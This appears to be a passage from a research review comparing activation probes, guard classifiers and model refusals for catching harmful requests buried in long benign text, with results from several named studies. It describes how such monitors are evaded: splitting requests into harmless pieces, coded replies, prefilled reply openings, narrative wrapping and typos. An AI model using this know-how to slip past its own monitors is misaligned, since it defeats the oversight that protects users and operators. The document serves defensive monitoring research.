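Husieva and Alvarez ran a similar test with benign filler, but they measured how well harmful goals could be told apart from harmless ones, not how much each score changed. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared scores for the same words, but those words followed an escalating conversation, which changes the meaning of a reply in a way that unrelated code probably does not.

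## Whether probes resist embedding better than refusals

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for Gemini missed only 3 per cent of harmful requests in very long prompts, but they do not report how often Gemini itself refused those prompts. Their result therefore does not show whether probes hold up better than refusals, which would need a separate test.

### What a fair comparison needs

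A researcher would test one model with the same harmful requests placed at different positions in filler of different lengths, and with harmless requests in the same filler. For each input, a judge would read the model's full reply and record whether it refused, and a probe would score the model's activations.

The harmless inputs matter because a model that refused everything would have a perfect record on the harmful ones. Refusal has no adjustable threshold, so the researcher would set the probe's threshold to flag as many harmless inputs as the model refuses. For a condition $c$, such as a harmful share of 1 per cent at the start of the input, the probe's advantage is

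$$G(c) = H_{\text{probe}}(c) - H_{\text{refusal}}(c)$$

where $H$ is the fraction of harmful inputs caught. If probes resist embedding better, $G$ should grow as the harmful share shrinks. A positive $G$ on short prompts would show only that the probe is the better detector in general.

A researcher comparing probes with refusals would have to match their false-alarm rates again at every prompt length, because Hadeliya and colleagues found that padding raised refusals in one model and lowered them in another. An operator would also want results with the threshold set on short prompts and left unchanged for longer ones, since many monitors run that way.

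Refusal counts also cannot distinguish a model that has lost the harmfulness signal from one that has it but fails to use it. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that the two call for opposite remedies. The first needs more or better safety training data, and the second needs a better way of reading out the signal.

No published study appears to meet all these conditions. Mishra and colleagues come closest. They compared monitors with refusals at matched false-alarm rates, but used short, reworded requests. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) is the next closest, and also compared monitors with refusals on short requests. Kramár and colleagues come third. They used long inputs but did not include refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the study behind Anthropic's production safeguards, is fourth.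 It tested whole systems against human attackers.

| Study | Refusals and probe compared on the same requests | False-alarm rates matched | Probe pools over tokens | Share or position varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Karne | Yes | Between monitors only | In one of three probes | No |
| Kramár and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Long and short inputs; three positions, reported together |
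| Cunningham and colleagues | No | Between classifiers only | Yes | No |

### Probes and refusals on short requests

In Mishra and colleagues' study, probes that read the end of the request did no better overall than the models' refusals, but the result depended on how the request was reworded. Refusals caught 65 per cent of harmful requests written in slang, dialect or misspelled words, and most of these probes caught fewer. Most of the probes caught more than refusals did when the request was wrapped in a legitimate-sounding argument, which is the rewording most like adding benign filler. This is a hint that probes might resist embedding better than refusals, although they still missed most of these requests.

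Mishra and colleagues also split a probe's advantage into two parts. If the model refuses a fraction $r$ of harmful requests, and the probe catches a fraction $h_{\text{ref}}$ of those and $h_{\text{ans}}$ of the ones that the model answers, then

$$G = -\,r\,(1 - h_{\text{ref}}) + (1 - r)\,h_{\text{ans}}$$

For Latent Guard's formula at the decision token, the median values were $r = 0.32$, $h_{\text{ref}} = 0.94$ and $h_{\text{ans}} = 0.18$. The probe therefore loses about 2 percentage points on requests the model refused and gains about 12 on requests it answered.

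That gain may disappear when the harmful request is embedded in benign text. Mishra and colleagues tested 38 combinations of probe, token and training data, and every one that clearly beat refusal also tracked the particular model's tendency to refuse. The combinations that were largely independent of that tendency gained at most 3 points. If filler makes a model less likely to refuse, a probe that tracks this tendency will probably weaken too. But none of the 38 combinations pooled over tokens, so the study doesn't show how well a probe would do if it could read a harmful span far from the end of the input.

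#### A pooled probe on indirect wording

Karne tested a pooled probe. The study took 647 harmful requests and wrote each one in three ways, from indirect to blunt, while keeping its purpose the same. Gemma 4 31B answered only 12 of the blunt versions in at least one of eight attempts, but 340 of the indirect ones. Karne set every monitor to flag 1 per cent of 10,000 ordinary harmless prompts. These are the results for the indirect versions:

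| Monitor | Flagged, of requests the model refused | Flagged, of requests it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last token of the request | 67% | 21% |
| Probe with attention pooling | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 120B | 63% | 55% |

The model refused 307 of the 647 indirect requests in all eight attempts. The pooled probe would catch about 75 of the other 340, raising the total caught from 47 to 59 per cent. A probe is therefore useful alongside refusal, but it would still miss most of those 340. Pooling hardly helped, probably because these requests were short and had no filler to exclude.

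The overlap occurred because the harmfulness reading fell together with refusal. Among the 344 requests that the model refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly, the reading dropped by 3.8 standard deviations of the scores for ordinary prompts. The drop was mostly a mistake, since two independent graders both judged 297 of the 344 answers harmful. Filler that leaves a blunt request intact might not weaken the probe, but embedding that also softens the request would probably weaken both the probe and refusal.

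### Anthropic's probe for late-arriving harm

Constitutional Classifiers are Anthropic's safeguards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They learn from synthetic conversations based on a written set of rules, the "constitution". The 2026 version adds a linear probe that reads the guarded model's activations while that model processes the prompt and writes its reply.

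For each token $t$, the probe joins the activations from all layers into one list $\psi_t$ and computes a score $z_t = w^{\top}\psi_t + b$. During training, Cunningham and colleagues average the scores of the latest 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$. In use, they replace this 16-token window with a moving average that requires storing only one number.

#### A loss weighted to the most suspicious tokens

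Each training label covers a whole conversation, which causes a problem when the harm comes late. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless text, and only one of them later becomes harmful. An ordinary loss would ask the probe to call the shared opening harmful in one case and harmless in the other, so it would push the score there towards a probability of 0.5. The researchers avoid this by weighting each token's loss according to how suspicious the probe already finds it:

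$$L = \sum_t a_t\, \ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_k e^{\bar z_k}}$$

Here $y$ is the label and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy penalty.

Suppose a harmful conversation has 100 harmless tokens followed by 20 harmful ones, and they score −4 and +4 respectively, as we would want. With equal weights, the loss would be 3.35, because the conversation is labelled harmful and all 100 harmless tokens count as errors. With the suspicion weights, those tokens receive only 0.2 per cent of the total weight and the loss is 0.02, so training barely changes the scores.

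The same weights penalize false alarms heavily, because a high-scoring token in a harmless conversation receives most of the weight. This matches how the system works, since one flag is enough to stop the reply.

The weights come from a softmax, however, so a long enough harmless opening can still draw weight away from the harmful tokens. With 100,000 harmless tokens before the same 20 harmful ones, the opening would receive 63 per cent of the weight and the loss would rise to about 2.5. The method therefore works better for harm that comes late in an ordinary conversation than for harm at the end of a very long document.

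#### Results against separate classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 conversations in which people tried to get harmful information from a model. They compared it with two classifiers built from separate language models, a small one based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and another about a third of that size. At the thresholds used, all three flagged 0.1 per cent of a public set of ordinary conversations.

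When the probe used activations from all layers, about 1.4 per cent of attacks got past it, which was better than the smaller classifier and almost as good as the Haiku one. Using fewer layers gave worse results, as did removing the 16-token average or the weighted loss. The researchers estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters.

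The probe's errors also overlapped less with the Haiku classifier's than the two classifiers' errors did with each other. Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone. This is some evidence that reading activations offers something beyond saving compute, a question McKenzie and colleagues had left open.

The test gives little evidence about very long inputs because the researchers cut every conversation at 20,000 tokens, about a fiftieth of the length of Kramár and colleagues' long prompts. They also do not report how results vary with the share of harmful text or its position, or how often the guarded model refused on the same conversations. The 1.4 per cent figure therefore cannot show that probes have an advantage over refusals.

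### Harm split into harmless pieces

Some attacks split a harmful request into pieces that are each harmless and spread them through a larger text. Any monitor that scores the pieces separately will miss the request, whatever its threshold, because none of the scores reflects what the pieces mean together. Chunked detection worked well for guard models when the harmful span was intact, but it would fail in the same way if the pieces fell into different chunks.

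A probe that scores tokens is less restricted, because the activation at a later token can include information about earlier ones. The probe still depends on the model having combined the pieces by that point. Often nothing requires the model to combine them until it starts to answer, so the harm may first be visible in the reply.

A monitor that reads only the reply can also fail, because an attacker can ask for an answer in coded language that looks innocent without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced separate classifiers for the prompt and the reply with an *exchange classifier*, a language model that reads the two together as the reply appears.

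The researchers paid people to attack both systems and counted serious failures, meaning attacks that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The separate classifiers had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries, and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, about half the rate. The counts are small, however, and if the two systems were equally strong, a gap at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur by chance about one time in four. Two later systems that also judged the prompt and reply together had 5 failures in 569,000 queries and 1 in 198,000. These results make chance a less likely explanation, although the researchers had changed the models and some of the test's rules by then.

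Splitting and disguising a request also makes the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of difficult science questions, two such attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74 per cent to 32 per cent in one case and 49 per cent in the other. The model has to reassemble the request and disguise its answer as well as solve the problem.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) gives a related reason to keep monitoring activations after the prompt ends. Five defences that read only the prompt all failed when an attacker supplied the opening of the model's reply, because the activations at the end of the prompt resembled those for ordinary help. A probe on the first few tokens the model then wrote could detect the harm. This fits Chua and colleagues' finding that the harmfulness reading can rise once a model begins to answer a disguised request.

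### The case against probes

Probes often do badly on kinds of input absent from their training data. *False Sense of Security* reports probes that classified more than 98 per cent of familiar prompts correctly. But a probe for Llama 3.1 70B, trained on one set of forbidden questions, recognised at most 0.5 per cent of the harmful requests in two other sets. These probes read only the last token at the last layer and used a fixed threshold. McKenzie and colleagues' pooled probes ranked unfamiliar conversations well, so probes do not always fail on new kinds of input.

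#### False alarms on technical text

When a harmful request is embedded in harmless text about a dangerous subject, the surrounding text may itself set off the probe. For *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) wrote pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same topic, such as one to deploy malicious software and one to analyse it after an attack. Probes for five models had AUROCs of at least 0.996 on ordinary harmful and harmless requests, but only 0.70 to 0.86 on 70 of the matched pairs. At their original thresholds, the probes caught at least 94 per cent of the harmful requests but also flagged 69 to 99 per cent of the harmless ones.

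A probe like this would flag a long security manual whether or not it contained a harmful request, so it would seem to resist embedding very well if the researcher tested only harmful inputs.

Other studies found the same weakness. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one probe's false-alarm rate was 1.8 per cent on the data used to set its threshold, but 26 per cent on another set of harmless prompts. Anthropic's probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

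#### Requests woven into their surroundings

Kramár and colleagues' results show that a probe can do well at detecting harmful requests surrounded by a lot of filler and still fail when the request is part of the surrounding text. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro turn short attacks into stories that wove the request in naturally, and used an automated check to confirm that the resulting answers were harmful. The selected probe missed 42 per cent of these stories, compared with 9 per cent of the short attacks. It also missed 26 per cent of conversations that gradually became harmful.

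Gemini 2.5 Flash, suitably prompted as a monitor, missed 21 per cent of the stories and 14 per cent of the conversations. It wrongly flagged 14 per cent of short, legitimate security questions, compared with the probe's 7 per cent, but only 0.3 per cent of ordinary short prompts, compared with the probe's 0.7 per cent. The language model's advantage may therefore come partly from a greater tendency to flag anything about security. Even so, the probe had much more trouble with a story of ordinary length than with hundreds of thousands of tokens of code, so length alone is a poor measure of how well a request is hidden.

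Attackers can also adapt to the probe itself, as they can to a model's refusals.

#### Ordinary typos

Even changes not meant as an attack can make a probe fail. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B to detect malicious prompts from the last token of the user's message. They then made about three small changes to each message, such as hitting a neighbouring key or replacing a question mark with a full stop. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, detection fell from 97.4 to 85.4 per cent, although the AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993.

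The cause was mostly the typos' effect on nearby activations. A typo rotated the activation at the changed token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but within about ten tokens the effect was less than 15 per cent as large. Several of the changes were near the end of the message, where the probe read the activations. A more complex classifier at the same token lost 12.5 points, so the probe's position mattered more than its design.

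Typos also sometimes changed whether a model refused. The researchers compared answers to 294 pairs of harmful prompts, with and without typos, across three models. Typos changed the decision in 27 pairs, 12 times from answering to refusing and 15 times from refusing to answering. These prompts differed from those in the probe test, so the comparison is not matched, but the results give no evidence that a last-token probe is steadier than refusal.

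### Pooling and more varied training

Pooling over the whole message almost eliminated the loss from typos near the end. The researchers also tried a harsher test with a typo in every second word, where the choice of pooling rule mattered much more:

| Probe | Detection lost, a few typos | Detection lost, typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 12.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Linear, mean of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 points | 4.5 points |
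| Small neural network, mean of all tokens | 0.3 points | 16.8 points |
| Attention pooling | 0.5 points | 3.8 points |
| MultiMax | 0.5 points | 3.9 points |

Averaging over all tokens protects a probe against a damaged reading at one token, but not against damage throughout the text. Attention pooling and MultiMax can rely on the tokens that still look informative. Unlike a mean, they can also isolate a short harmful span, although in a very long input they need suitable training or thresholds to do so.

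Operators who want to keep a last-token probe have two other options. Training it on messages with typos reduced the loss from 12.0 to 3.7 points. Adding about 30 tokens of fixed text after the user's message and reading the probe at the end of that text reduced the loss to 0.6 points. The system discards the added text before the model replies, so it does not affect the reply.

These repairs don't solve a much larger problem, which is that the last-token probe performs poorly on datasets left out of its training. With no added typos and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it caught only 39 per cent of malicious prompts from those datasets. The extra text raised this to 47 per cent.

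Probe performance also depends on what the added text instructs the model to do. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) told the model to classify the user's message and read the probe after that instruction. Compared with no added text, this raised AUROC in 22 of 27 combinations of model and unfamiliar dataset, with average gains per model of up to about 4 points. An instruction to sort messages into classes called only "A" and "B" worked about as well as one that named "malicious" and "benign". The instruction also improved most pooled probes. It might cause a model to carry information about a buried request to the end of the input, but the study did not vary the amount of filler.

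#### What varied training has to include

More training data helps only if it separates harm from the features that usually accompany it. Schwarz found that training on matched pairs restored the distinction between harmful and harmless requests on the same topic in the three models tested. The linear probe that Mishra and colleagues trained on 2,000 examples of each kind still detected harmful requests wrapped in an argument. But when they adjusted its threshold for harmless requests with alarming words, it flagged 59 per cent of elaborately disguised harmless requests, so the training had moved some of the false alarms to another kind of text.

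Karne showed how this happens with a guard model, Qwen3Guard. Before further training, it caught 24 per cent of the indirect requests that the target model answered. Training on indirect, direct and blunt versions of harmful requests raised this to 98 per cent, but the guard then flagged 16 per cent of harmless requests with indirect wording. It had learned to treat indirect wording as a warning sign. Adding harmless requests in the same three styles lowered false alarms to 1 per cent and detection to 89 per cent.

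The same principle should apply to filler, although Karne did not train a probe this way. Long documents, code and technical language need to appear in both the harmful and the harmless training examples. Otherwise a probe may learn to classify long technical inputs as harmless, or as harmful.

### Passing doubtful cases to a language model

A *cascade* runs a cheap monitor on everything and sends only some inputs to an expensive one. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds on the probe's score $p$:

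$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & p \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask the language model} & \tau_1 < p < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & p \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

A cascade of the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. The error was lowest when the probe passed about 8 per cent of cases to Flash. Sending Flash more cases made the results worse, because the probe was more reliable than Flash on cases with extreme scores. The error bars were wide and overlapped for most settings, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

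Anthropic's production system sends every conversation above a probe threshold to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. For these conversations, the final score combines both monitors:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic for a month from 1 December 2025, as a trial alongside the live service. The probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage, which cleared about 99 per cent of those conversations, so the full system marked 0.05 per cent of traffic for refusal. The system needed about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier alone. In the tests with paid attackers, it had one serious failure in 198,000 queries, after an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts.

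The two rates help explain why a cascade suits embedded requests. A probe acting alone could flag only 0.05 per cent of traffic without refusing more users. As a first stage it can flag about 110 times as much, so it can use a far lower threshold and catch a harmful span with a weak score. The production figures do not show how many such spans it caught, because no one knows which conversations were harmful.

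#### What a second stage cannot repair

If the first stage misses a fraction $m_1$ of harmful inputs and the second stage clears a fraction $m_2$ of those it receives, the cascade misses

$$m_1 + (1 - m_1)\,m_2$$

With miss rates of 3 and 6 per cent, the combined miss rate would be 8.8 per cent, worse than either monitor alone. The first stage therefore needs a very low miss rate, which requires a low threshold and a pooling rule that does not dilute the signal from a short harmful span. Combining the two scores, as Anthropic does, also keeps the second stage from overriding a high probe score by itself.

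Karne found little benefit from combining monitors. None of the 21 possible pairs beat the best single monitor when either monitor in a pair could flag a request and the pair's total false-alarm rate was capped at 1 per cent. Averaging the two monitors' scores beat it for only one pair. Cunningham and colleagues did find a gain, but they combined two monitors that had similar accuracy and had learned from the same kind of data. They also tested attacks on only one narrow subject and chose the weights for the average using the test data. Karne's monitors differed widely in accuracy, and all were weak on indirectly worded requests, which averaging could not fix.

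The second stage also has to handle long inputs. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) describes tests of seven language-model monitors on records of agents' work that ranged from 2 to 64 turns. Two monitors that were nearly perfect on short records were barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-record results predicted the drop. A probe can find a buried request and send it to a language model that overlooks it, so an operator has to test both stages on inputs as long as those users send.
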